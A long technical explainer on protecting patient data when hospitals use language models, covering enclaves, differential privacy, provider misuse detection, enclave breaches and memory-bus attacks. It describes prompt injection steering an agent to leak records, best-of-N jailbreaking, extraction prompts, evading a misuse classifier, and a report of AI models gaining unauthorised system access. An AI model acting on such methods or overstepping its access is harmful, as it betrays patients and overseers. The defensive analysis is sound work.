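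Omega sends every tool call through a checker that the agent can't alter. The user's rules can list permitted tools and email addresses, restrict the contents of a request, limit the number of calls or require the user's approval. The hidden text may still fool the model, but the checker blocks the email. The rules have to be narrow, though, because if the hospital permits any search of the drug database, a manipulated agent could put the patient's name in the search box. It would also be safer to keep the password out of the model's prompt and have the checker add it to each approved request.

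Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine, which made each step 5% to 20% faster than giving every agent its own. It was still 36% slower on average than ordinary containers with an unprotected GPU. The design uses AMD's privilege levels to separate the agents from the checker, but the prototype did not include this separation. The researchers estimated that it would add no more than 0.03% overhead, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. But no one can test whether a compromised agent could get past the separation until someone builds it.

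### When the approved output reveals the data

Even if every stage works as intended, the jointly trained model that hospital A receives could leak hospital B's patient records, because language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data. For example, a doctor at A who types the opening of a letter about a rare disease might see the model complete it with details of a patient at B. No improvement to the enclave's isolation would prevent this leak, because the enclave ran as both hospitals approved.

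A model's answers about a document can also reveal secrets in it. Duddu and He ran three small language models in an enclave, gave them documents with certain details marked as secret, and had other parties ask questions. The models revealed the secrets in 57% to 100% of answers to prompts designed to extract them. The researchers then trained the models to resist such prompts and added a second model that checked each answer and rewrote it if necessary. Word-for-word leaks fell to about 1%, but up to 5% of answers still leaked a secret when the question asked the model to describe it or spell it out.

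Those results depend on knowing in advance which details are secret. The count of paraphrased leaks may also be too low, because one model, Qwen3-8B, both filtered the answers and judged whether they still leaked. The check added 8.6 seconds to an answer that otherwise took 2 to 3 seconds, and a rewrite added another 29.4 seconds.

For statistics, Microsoft lets data owners choose which columns a query may use and set a minimum number of rows for the input and for each group in the output. The minimums block a query about a single patient, but two permitted queries can together reveal that patient's data. If one query shows that 7 of the 40 patients on a ward have hepatitis, and a second that leaves out one named patient shows 6 of 39, the named patient has hepatitis. Whoever approves the queries has to compare each new query with earlier ones.

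**Differential privacy** limits what anyone can learn about one person from a result, even by combining it with other information. Let D be the full set of records and D′ the same set without one patient. A training program M satisfies the basic definition if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S),

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The smaller ε is, the less the result depends on any one patient. To achieve this (in practice with a small allowance for failure), the program limits how much each patient's letters can change the model in one step, then adds enough random noise to hide a change of that size.

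The strength of the guarantee depends on ε. Suppose someone at hospital A thinks there is a 1% chance that a neighbour's records were in the training data. With ε = 1, the model can raise that estimate to at most 2.7%, but with ε = 5 it could raise it to 60%. The guarantee must also cover each patient rather than each letter. If it covers each letter with ε = 1, a patient with 20 letters has a guarantee of only ε = 20, which is practically worthless.

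More noise gives better privacy but a less accurate model. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* warns that a medical model can be private and still perform too poorly for safe clinical use. The hospitals would have to test the model at several values of ε before agreeing on one. They should run those tests inside the enclave, because every trial model they take out of it reveals a little more about the same patients.

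## Detecting misuse when the provider cannot read the data

Private inference hides both a hospital's requests and an attacker's from the provider. Providers examine traffic to find people who use models for fraud or cyberattacks, sometimes with a login stolen from an honest customer.

A classifier, here a program that sorts requests into harmless and suspicious ones, can check each request as it arrives and then discard it. This is compatible with zero data retention (ZDR), although Anthropic keeps the classifier's results even for ZDR customers. A classifier that discards each request can't detect an attack spread over many requests. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both decided that their strongest models needed a check that could detect such attacks. At first, Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days. OpenAI proposed leaving the data with the customer, and Anthropic announced a similar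 design within two weeks.

### Attacks that no single request reveals

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of working, the probability that at least one of 500 works is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. A system can easily detect that the 500 requests are related, but only if it still has the earlier ones.

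In other attacks, each request looks innocent on its own. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Together, the questions may point to a planned break-in.

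*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation that Anthropic documented in September and that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The user is not always to blame, since on 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its own Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

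Any system that detects patterns of misuse across requests has to keep some information about earlier ones, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report from CBINEWS. The dispute is over how much to keep, where to store it and who may look at it.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts to its Covered Models, and the models' answers, to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers them. The Covered Models are Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and their successors. The rule mainly affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), because Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations.

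By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored data. When an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets a limit of two years for flagged conversations. When customers use the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's platform, the cloud company stores their data instead.

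At 500 letters a day, the rule would leave about 15,000 of the hospital's prompts, with patient records in them, on another company's servers at any time. That might still be legal. Anthropic tells American customers with health data to use its arrangement for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and says they do not need zero data retention as well. In Europe, retention by the provider is awkward to approve under data protection law and the special rules for health and financial records, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

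In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success", but called it essential for stopping attacks that span multiple requests. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that companies found it difficult to use the strongest models with sensitive information under the rule. The Wall Street Journal interpreted OpenAI's announcement of 19 August as a bid for these dissatisfied customers.

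### Moving the log to the customer's account

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers. Pogorelec reports that eight members of a financial-sector security group that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks spent months working with Anthropic on who would hold the data and the keys, and when, if ever, a person could look at the data. By late November, EFS was in public beta.

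The main change, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, is that the hospital stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, access rules and audit log. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. If they find a pattern, they create a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The hospital's security team collects it and investigates.

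Where the hospital buys the model determines who runs the detection. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own managed service, the cloud company runs the checks and the data never leaves its environment. The hospital must therefore trust Amazon or Google, rather than Anthropic, with the plaintext.

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the hospital pays its cloud company for storing and transferring the data. Under EFS, the hospital can't submit new jobs to Anthropic's service for processing large batches of requests or use Anthropic's hosted agents. If the hospital manages its own encryption key, it also can't guarantee the format of a Covered Model's answers, which it might want to do for a medication list. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so the hospital should check that it has turned on all three.

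Anthropic calls this arrangement ZDR, though a copy of every prompt still exists. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) made this objection when the plan was still a rumour, arguing that controlling a mandatory copy is different from having no copy. The hospital gains something by holding the copy, because it already stores patients' records and has staff with permission to read them. But it must also defend a new archive, and a thief who broke into it would find records, questions and answers together. Anthropic also reserves the right in its documentation to keep flagged conversations for up to two years "even with ZDR", and this appears to apply to EFS customers too.

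Anthropic gave eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. For part of the autumn, it therefore served its strongest models to some customers without the retention it had called essential weeks earlier. It may have judged that these organisations posed little risk, but the exception suggests that retention was not essential for them.

### OpenAI's alert without the prompt

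OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing. For the hospital, it would work like this:

1. The hospital sends a patient's record to the model. OpenAI's existing safety systems check the request by itself.
2. The prompt and the answer go into storage that the hospital controls. In August, OpenAI was also developing a version that uses its own servers, with the data encrypted under the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff would have no copy of those keys.
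3. An automated system examines related requests together.
4. If it finds a suspicious pattern, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, while the hospital receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act, for example by restricting the account.
6. The hospital investigates using its own records. If it wants to appeal, it can choose to show OpenAI the relevant conversations.

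The rule that staff never see content has one exception. American law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so even under zero data retention (ZDR), it keeps images that its classifier flags and has people review them.

The Next Web reported that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September and now refers to one in its documentation. In the same documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers after telling them in writing. It can then move those customers to one of two other arrangements, Private Retention or Safety Retention.

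| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers are stored | Who can read them at the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30-day retention | With Anthropic or the cloud company | Automated systems, and approved reviewers after a flag |
| Anthropic, EFS with all options on | In the customer's cloud account | Automated systems only |
| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | Automated systems only |
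| OpenAI, Private Retention | With OpenAI, encrypted | Automated systems, and staff only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if a classifier flags them | Automated systems and staff |

Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review, so a patient's record could be kept without triggering an alert. Safety Retention, which resembles Anthropic's original rule, applies when OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Both companies prefer to leave the data with the customer but have kept a way to retain it themselves, so their policies are closer than their August announcements suggested.

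### What the hospital can enforce, and what an enclave would add

The hospital can enforce part of the arrangement without an enclave by using its own storage and keys. Its cloud account can log each time the monitoring system reads the archive, and the hospital can withdraw the key, though the provider would presumably then cut off its access to the model.

But the monitoring system, like the model, needs plaintext. Once the system has decrypted a record, the hospital depends on the provider's assurance that it keeps no copy, that no employee inspects its memory and that it outputs only the alert. OpenAI's August post and Anthropic's September announcement don't mention enclaves or attestation. The protections they describe rely on company policy and internal access controls that a customer cannot check.

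The techniques for checking them exist. Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, argues that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safety checks without making routine human access the default. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds its privacy infrastructure. OpenAI's new private inference service, which promises attested environments, may need such a design, because the company's ordinary servers should no longer have the plaintext. One way to build it would be:

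1. The provider puts the classifier in an enclave, together with a small program that controls everything that leaves.
2. The hospital's key broker checks the enclave's attestation and releases the key to the archive.
3. The classifier examines the last 30 days of requests in protected memory.
4. The control program sends the provider a category and a severity, and encrypts the full alert for the hospital.
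5. The enclave deletes the plaintext.

The hospital would want to know what the classifier does, but the provider has to keep it secret because an attacker with a copy could test different wordings on their own computer until one passed. Separating the classifier from the control program solves part of this problem. The provider can publish the control program, which determines what leaves the enclave, and keep the classifier's weights private. It can also update the classifier every week to recognise new attacks without asking the hospital to approve a new measurement, provided that the control program stays the same and treats the classifier as untrusted. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems of such systems.

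A secret classifier could still leak information through its alerts. If an alert can have any of ten categories and four levels of severity, there are 40 possible messages, so each alert can carry log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, which is enough to reveal the result of one blood test. Copying a kilobyte of text from a record would take about 1,500 alerts, so the control program should limit how many it sends, and the hospital should receive a copy of each.

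The control program can't show whether the classifier is accurate or fair. To check this, an auditor would have to examine the classifier in confidence, or test it inside an enclave on examples the provider hasn't seen, as OpenMined's pilots did with language models.

### Acting on an alert that may be wrong

The hospital could easily trigger a false alarm. A microbiologist might ask the model how to grow a dangerous bacterium for a diagnostic test, and a week later ask which antibiotics no longer kill it. An investigator who saw only a category and a severity could not tell that this was laboratory work, though it would probably be clear within a minute of reading both conversations.

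False alarms can outnumber real ones even when the classifier is good. Suppose a provider monitors a million accounts, 20 of which belong to attackers. If the classifier catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it raises 18 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers.

Somebody therefore has to read the conversations that triggered the alerts. Anthropic agrees that human review helps to confirm misuse and clear false positives, but reports that many customers insisted on using their own employees as reviewers. That suits the hospital, whose staff can recognise a routine laboratory question, but it also gives them more work. Gogia argues in CBINEWS that ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

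If OpenAI restricts the hospital's account because of a false alarm, the hospital can investigate privately but may have to disclose patients' conversations to win an appeal. Enclaves could limit that disclosure. For example, the hospital and OpenAI could agree on a second classifier, or a larger model, that reviews the disputed conversations in protected memory and returns only a verdict. Neither company has described such a procedure, and Tetali also lists appeals as an open problem.

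Leaving the investigation to the customer works less well when the customer is the attacker. An honest hospital wants to hear that a thief is using its login, but a criminal group that receives the same alert will ignore it or change its methods. OpenAI receives a signal it can act on, whereas in Anthropic's description of EFS, the flags go directly to the customer. Anthropic presumably still keeps enough information to enforce its own rules, as it does under ordinary ZDR. Restricting these arrangements to approved organisations also reduces the risk.

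A customer who controls the archive can delete entries from it, and so can an intruder with an administrator's password. The provider could keep a salted hash of each request to detect missing or altered entries.

Attacks that involve several organisations are harder to detect. If a thief steals logins from three hospitals and divides the work among them, each archive contains a third of the evidence, and the provider may receive three mild alerts with nothing to link them. A provider that held all the traffic could compare the conversations directly. This is probably the best remaining argument for central retention, and it may become stronger with AI agents that can run many accounts at once. A shared enclave could make the same comparison without showing the conversations to anyone, but every hospital would have to release its key to the enclave.

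### No detection rates

It is hard to judge how much safety these designs give up, because OpenAI's post and Anthropic's announcement include no detection rates, false-alarm rates or comparison with human review. No independent test appears to be public. The September operation against 50 organisations shows that attacks can span many sessions, but it is not evidence that EFS would have caught them.

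The provider could test detection without much difficulty by hiding a known attack, split across several sessions, in a month of ordinary traffic. It could then compare how often three methods catch the attack: checking each request alone, automated review of the whole month, and automated review followed by a human investigator. Repeating the test with the attack divided among several customers would show how much central retention improves detection.

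False alarms in real use are harder to count because only the customer can read the conversation behind an alert. The provider learns that an alert was wrong only if the customer says so.

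## Flaws in the software inside the enclave

An enclave protects data from the host but not from the software inside the enclave. An attacker who takes control of the model server through a bug can read everything the server reads, including the patient's record, and attestation normally doesn't reveal the takeover.

In November 2026, attackers broke into NEAR AI and Phala, two companies that sell private inference, and a researcher reported a design flaw at a third, Venice. Nobody has reported a chip failure in any of these cases.

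### NEAR AI's missing password

NEAR AI serves open-weight models with SGLang, an open-source inference engine. Miller explains that SGLang has an administrative function that can run new code, and that operators should protect it with a password. NEAR AI had not set one. The company's proxy, which receives requests from outside, should still have blocked access to the function, but it also had a bug. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used both weaknesses to run code on an inference server.

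According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker could have watched requests that the server processed on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded the account details of about 100 users from another system and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older service that ran outside the enclaves. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened stored conversations or uploaded files.

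If the hospital had sent its letters to that server, attestation would have correctly shown that a genuine enclave was running the approved, published software. It could not have shown that the software had a flaw an attacker could exploit. The missing password was visible in the configuration, which NEAR AI also publishes.

NEAR AI has since fixed the flaw on all its inference servers, replaced its credentials and reported the problem to the SGLang project. It says it now examines the inference software as rigorously as it examines the enclave. In its report, NEAR AI blames a vulnerability in SGLang, whereas Miller puts much of the responsibility on NEAR AI's own configuration and proxy.

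The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) reports that NEAR AI had not named the affected versions of SGLang by 10 November, so other operators could not easily tell whether they had the same problem. The company also had not said whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server, or whether those requests included chats from Leo, the assistant in the Brave browser.

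### A server in developer mode at Phala

Phala runs models only inside enclaves, but an attacker was able to read its customers' requests. Miller reports that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. The attack also depended on breaking into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the enclave. Miller thinks a properly used enclave would have stopped the theft.

Outsiders had found similar problems earlier. In May, *Is private inference real yet?*, a dashboard that Miller runs, showed that all the models Phala itself served through the reseller RedPill ran on a development version of the operating system. This version let the operator install a key at start-up and log in remotely with full privileges. The attestation was otherwise sound, with a valid chip signature, a fresh nonce, a correctly bound encryption key and a genuine GPU. It also identified the development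 version, so a careful hospital could have refused to send records, but no check by the hospital could have made the service safe. Phala could have fixed this by switching to the production version, which has no remote login.

Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had separately reported that Phala's production traffic was passing through software left in a bypass mode. Miller does not say whether the bypass mode in November was the same setting.

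Phala had another breach that year, before the one in November. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes how, on 1 June, an attacker used a bug in the company's management interface to change confidential virtual machines belonging to other customers. Phala fixed the bug, reversed the changes and banned the accounts involved.

Phala had also made several attestation checks mandatory in dstack, the open-source software that starts and manages its enclaves. It had previously left those checks to each user. Stricter defaults are useful, but they can't protect a server if somebody has turned on a mode that bypasses them.

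Miller lists Phala among the three providers that OpenRouter apparently removed after Dragos's canary study. OpenRouter had not named them by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*. OpenRouter had supplied most of Phala's traffic, between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day, but has sent none since 11 November.

### Venice's unprotected reply key

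Venice resells models that run in enclaves operated by NEAR AI and Phala. Venice's server could replace the key that the enclave uses to encrypt each answer, and so expose the answer, because that key was sent unencrypted. A security researcher known as KTibow reported this in November. A discharge letter repeats much of the patient's record, so an exposed answer would be nearly as harmful as an exposed prompt.

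KTibow reported a weakness but no theft. Attestation showed that the prompt's encryption key belonged to a genuine enclave, which protected the record on its way in, but it could not show whether the reply key the enclave received belonged to the hospital. Venice could fix this by putting the reply key inside the encrypted request, but it does not appear to have announced this change.

When Bednar audited Venice's gateway in August, he found other weaknesses:

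- Somebody may be able to add a remote-login key to the enclave, and the attestation does not show whether anyone has.
- The approved settings allow public logs and detailed error messages, which could expose fragments of failed requests.
- The gateway records whether the next machine passed its attestation check, but carries on even if the check failed.

Bednar still considers the service better than an ordinary promise not to log.

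### Volunteers do most of the checking

Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these three services, zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack. NEAR AI and Phala both use dstack, and Venice therefore depends on it too. The audit covered the service that supplies programs with keys and attestations, and the files used to build the operating system. Because dstack is the layer beneath the inference engine, the audit would not have examined how NEAR AI configured SGLang. Miller also found no private inference provider with a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws in this software (a bug bounty).

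Most of the remaining checks come from volunteers. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every software image that NEAR AI has published since July, dozens in all. In August, teemoon noted that SGLang's control functions required no password. In September, it added that only NEAR AI's proxy kept outsiders away from those functions. But, as it later acknowledged, it did not notice that one of the functions could run code or that the proxy had a bug. NEAR AI still had not set a password when the attack happened in November.

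Four volunteer reviews between March and November, including Miller's own and two by Bednar, covered the relevant code but missed the flaw at Venice.

In May, Miller's dashboard rated NEAR AI Stage 1, one level above Phala's models, provided that customers used a particularly strict client. That rating mainly concerns whether an operator could secretly change the software. An ordinary bug in published, correctly measured software doesn't lower it, so a Stage 1 provider can still be easy to break into.

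The volunteers' checks have nevertheless caught problems. On 5 May, the strict client detected that NEAR AI was answering requests for a DeepSeek model with a Qwen model. The dashboard also records that Phala's verification software accepted results from Nvidia and Intel without checking their signatures.

### When two patients share a model server

Data can also leak from one customer to another. A model server handles many requests at once, and the enclave does not distinguish between different customers' data. Each conversation's KV cache occupies GPU memory that the server later reuses. Kang warns that if the server reads entries left over from one user's medical record, they could affect the next user's answer, even when every memory access is valid. In 2023, OpenAI briefly took ChatGPT offline because a caching bug had shown some users the titles and histories of other people's chats.

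In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused this kind of leak. They took over an older release of vLLM through a known vulnerability and made it use the first request's cache for all the others. Two test users, Alice and Bob, then introduced themselves at the same time, and the model greeted both as Alice. They also counted 31 published vulnerabilities in vLLM, which has 146,000 lines of code and received about 7,500 changes in a year.

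Their system, GIFT, assumes that an attacker may already control the serving program. It adds a small trusted program, the monitor, which alone controls the GPU. The hospital's request would go through these steps:

1. The hospital's software converts the record into tokens and encrypts each one with the hospital's key. It adds a random number to each token so that repeated words don't produce the same ciphertext.
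2. vLLM schedules the request and chooses where to put the data in GPU memory, but it handles only ciphertext.
3. The monitor decrypts the tokens, copies them to the GPU and records the hospital as the owner of that memory.
4. Before each GPU kernel starts, the monitor consults a rule, prepared in advance, that shows which inputs affect which outputs. If an output would mix two customers' data, the monitor refuses to start the kernel. Otherwise, it records the output's owner.
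5. The monitor encrypts the letter with the owner's key and returns it to vLLM.

If vLLM labels a request with the wrong owner, the decryption fails and no data leaks. The monitor also blocks kernels from reading memory that has no recorded owner, and clears the ownership records when the server releases the memory. The next patient's request therefore can't read data left over from the previous one.

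Tracking data through a GPU is normally slow. An earlier system that did it instruction by instruction made programs 2.5 to 5.7 times slower. GIFT tracks whole blocks of data instead, because one customer's data is usually stored together. For a simple kernel that adds the same list of H numbers to each row of a table, with one row for each of B requests, tracking every instruction takes 7 × B × H operations, while GIFT needs 2 × B + 1. With 64 requests of 5,120 values each, GIFT needs 129 operations instead of 2.3 million. The CPU can usually do this work while the GPU runs earlier kernels.

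Shi and colleagues also built GIFT-CC, which puts the monitor in a confidential virtual machine with a protected GPU, so the host can't read the data either. They tested both versions with vLLM and with DistServe, another serving program.

| Version and GPU | Compared with | Largest loss of throughput, vLLM | Largest loss of throughput, DistServe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT, A800 | An ordinary server | 4.1% | 2.3% |
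| GIFT-CC, H100 | An ordinary server | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| GIFT-CC, H100 | An enclave without GIFT | 1.7% | 2.4% |

With speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens for the large model to check, GIFT-CC lost up to 10.7% of its speed compared with an ordinary server. The loss was only 2.1% compared with an enclave without GIFT, so most of the slowdown came from Nvidia's encrypted link. A provider that already uses enclaves would therefore lose little speed by adding GIFT.

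GIFT-CC should also have protected the prompts at NEAR AI, because an attacker inside the inference engine would have found only ciphertext. But the researchers have not adapted it to SGLang, and their enclave tests used a single H100 and models with up to 32 billion parameters.

The researchers wrote the rules by hand for 29 families of kernels, and developers have to add more when a new model needs a new kind of kernel. If a kernel's source code isn't available, developers must infer its rule from tests, which may miss a leak.

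GIFT also works only if the serving program never needs to read or change the text. A misuse classifier that runs alongside vLLM on the processor, for example, would have to move behind the monitor, which would increase the amount of code that customers must trust. GIFT does not protect against side channels, which need other defences.

### Proving what a program cannot do

Reviewers can examine only some of the ways a program might behave. **Formal verification** proves mathematically that a program has a stated property in every case that the proof's model of the program covers. In December 2026, Kang's research group presented Confine, which combines such proofs with attestation. The proof establishes how a program handles data, the attestation shows that this program is running, and the client sends data only if both match its policy.

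**Verity**, one of Confine's two parts, is a service designed for verification that runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters. Its proofs show that a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and returns through the requesting client's encrypted channel. Data left over from one patient's request therefore can't affect another patient's letter. The proofs also cover the correctness of the model's computation and the reuse of private memory.

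**Bastion**, which the group developed with Intrinsic Technologies, verifies an existing program without modifying it: llama2.c, a small open-source engine for Llama 2 models. Bastion proves that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files, and that it can write output only to one designated pipe, a private channel to another program. The program therefore can't save a hidden copy of the prompt to disk. The proof covers the executable rather than the source code, so it would also catch an error introduced by the compiler. It holds for any set of weights in the supported Llama-2-7B format.

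These guarantees hold only if the enclave and its attestation work, the client rejects any program other than the verified one, and the mathematical model matches how the real machine behaves. With Bastion, the hospital must also trust whatever program reads from the pipe, since that program receives the letter and could store it. Bastion doesn't prove that the letter is correct.

The proof must also cover the right property. For instance, a program proven to write no files could still put one patient's data in another patient's answer.

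Both parts are very different from the systems hospitals would use. The number of parameters may not be the main obstacle, since Bastion's proof doesn't depend on the values of the weights. The serving code is a bigger problem. Bastion's proof covers a program of under a thousand lines that handles one conversation at a time on a CPU. vLLM and its libraries have about 3.6 million lines, run on GPUs and mix many customers' requests in each batch. vLLM alone receives about 20 changes a day, and any of them could invalidate a proof.

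Verifying only a small component that controls access to the data may be more practical. GIFT's monitor has 5,600 lines, which is much closer to the size of what Kang's group has verified. But a proof of the monitor would still depend on about 2.4 million lines of unverified code in the Linux kernel and Nvidia's driver beneath it.

### What would have helped in November

Providers don't have to wait for proofs. Several cheaper measures might have prevented or limited the problems at the three companies.

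| Measure | NEAR AI | Phala | Venice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep plaintext away from the inference engine | Would probably have protected the prompts | Little use if developer mode bypasses it | No effect on the reply key |
| Remove remote administration | Would have removed the function that the attacker reached | Would have closed the login route found in May; effect on the November breach unclear | No effect on the reply key |
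| Pay for an audit of the whole service | Could have connected the missing password with the proxy's bug | Should have caught the development software | Could have caught the reply key, though four volunteer reviews did not |
| Offer a bug bounty | Would have rewarded someone for pursuing teemoon's warning | Would have rewarded reports of developer modes | Might have brought KTibow's report sooner |

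Removing code is the most dependable of these measures, because an attacker can't use a function that isn't there. Apple's Private Cloud Compute has no remote login for this reason. But engineers can't log in to investigate a fault either, so they must rely on the few log messages the enclave is allowed to release, or reproduce the problem on a test machine. That makes developer modes tempting. Providers should therefore use separate machines and keys for testing, and clients should reject any measurement of a development version.

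Paid reviewers can find flaws that volunteers working from public evidence could easily miss. For example, Trail of Bits found that an insider at Meta could have run malicious code inside the enclave of WhatsApp's AI service by using settings that the measurement didn't cover.

An audit covers only the versions that the auditors examined. NEAR AI published dozens of images in a few months, and a provider that changes its software this often also needs someone to review each update. A bug bounty can help because it stays open after the auditors leave, and it pays for a complete attack rather than a list of suspicious settings. Smaller providers could offer much less than Apple's $1 million and still attract people who already look for these flaws unpaid.

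## Physical attacks and side channels

Even flawless software in an enclave depends on the hardware around it, which the cloud operator can physically access. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes enclaves as a way to separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from whoever controls the data. But the company that runs the chip usually also controls the building and decides who may open a server.

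A server's main memory is on removable modules, so everything the processor stores there crosses wires on the main board, called the memory bus. An interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket, can record or alter this traffic. Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that addresses cross the bus unencrypted, so an observer can tell which parts of its memory an enclave is using. Estimates once put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. In 2025, researchers published three far cheaper attacks that also reveal much more information.

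### Three attacks on the memory bus

| Attack | Tested on | Cost of the interposer set-up | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, including reading and writing on SGX |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The server's attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel's attestation key, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

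Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, while researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail. WireTap needs only second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the key took less than 45 minutes. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and tested it on fifth-generation Xeon and Zen 5 EPYC processors.

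All three attacks exploit the processor's deterministic encryption. The same value written to the same address gives the same ciphertext, and an old ciphertext still decrypts correctly.

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the bus. When the software signs an attestation report, it picks entries from a table using a few bits of a secret random number at a time. The observer can't read the entries but has seen each one's ciphertext, so matching the ciphertext on the bus reveals which entry the software picked and therefore the secret bits. If the software uses four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit number takes 64 picks. Anyone who recovers the whole number can calculate the signing key from the signature. TEE.fail needed to observe only one signature.

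AMD's ciphertext hiding doesn't prevent this, because it blocks only software and the ciphertext still crosses the bus.

Battering RAM instead redirects memory requests so that two addresses lead to the same place in the memory chips. AMD's table of page owners can't stop this, because the processor checks the address before the request leaves the chip and the interposer changes the destination afterwards. The researchers had achieved something similar in 2024 with about $10 of equipment and brief access to a memory module (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025, *BadRAM*). Intel and AMD responded by checking for duplicate addresses at start-up. Battering RAM gets past that check by creating the duplicates later.

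TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, because the interposer reads only one memory channel and the researchers had to steer the right data onto it. That would be a serious obstacle for a burglar but not for an operator, who controls the software and the hardware. KU Leuven also mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server.

### What one stolen key can vouch for

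The TEE.fail team took the key from a fully updated Intel machine that Intel's attestation system rated as trustworthy. An attacker with such a key can sign a report containing any measurements, for software running on any computer. The hospital would see a valid signature, the approved measurements and its own fresh nonce. The report would also contain the attacker's public key, so the hospital would encrypt the patient's record for an unprotected server. WireTap's developers told The Hacker News (2025) that a stolen key lets any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

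An attacker can obtain a key from one genuine machine, bought second-hand and opened at home, without entering the provider's data centre. The attacker still has to get the hospital's software to connect to the wrong server, which is easy for a dishonest provider or reseller and harder for a stranger.

A key broker may be a better target. If it accepts a forged report, it releases the key to the hospital's ten-year archive, even though those records were never on the attacked machine. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated a comparable loss on Secret Network, a blockchain whose enclaves share one master key. They extracted a private key from one participant's enclave and used it to obtain the master key.

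The GPU's attestation report doesn't help either. TEE.fail describes passing Nvidia's attestation with a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer, while running a language model's front end without an enclave. Software in the confidential virtual machine normally ties the GPU to the processor, but the only proof that this software is running is the processor's report. Forging that report broke the connection without attacking Nvidia's chip.

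A stolen signing key does not decrypt the memory of other servers, so if the hospital's record reaches a genuine enclave in a well-guarded building, the thief can't read it there.

### The manufacturers' replies

Intel (2025) replied that WireTap and Battering RAM are outside the scope of its memory encryption, and that it would not issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) page extends the same answer to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Nvidia's threat model excludes probing inside the GPU's package, but TEE.fail didn't require such probing.

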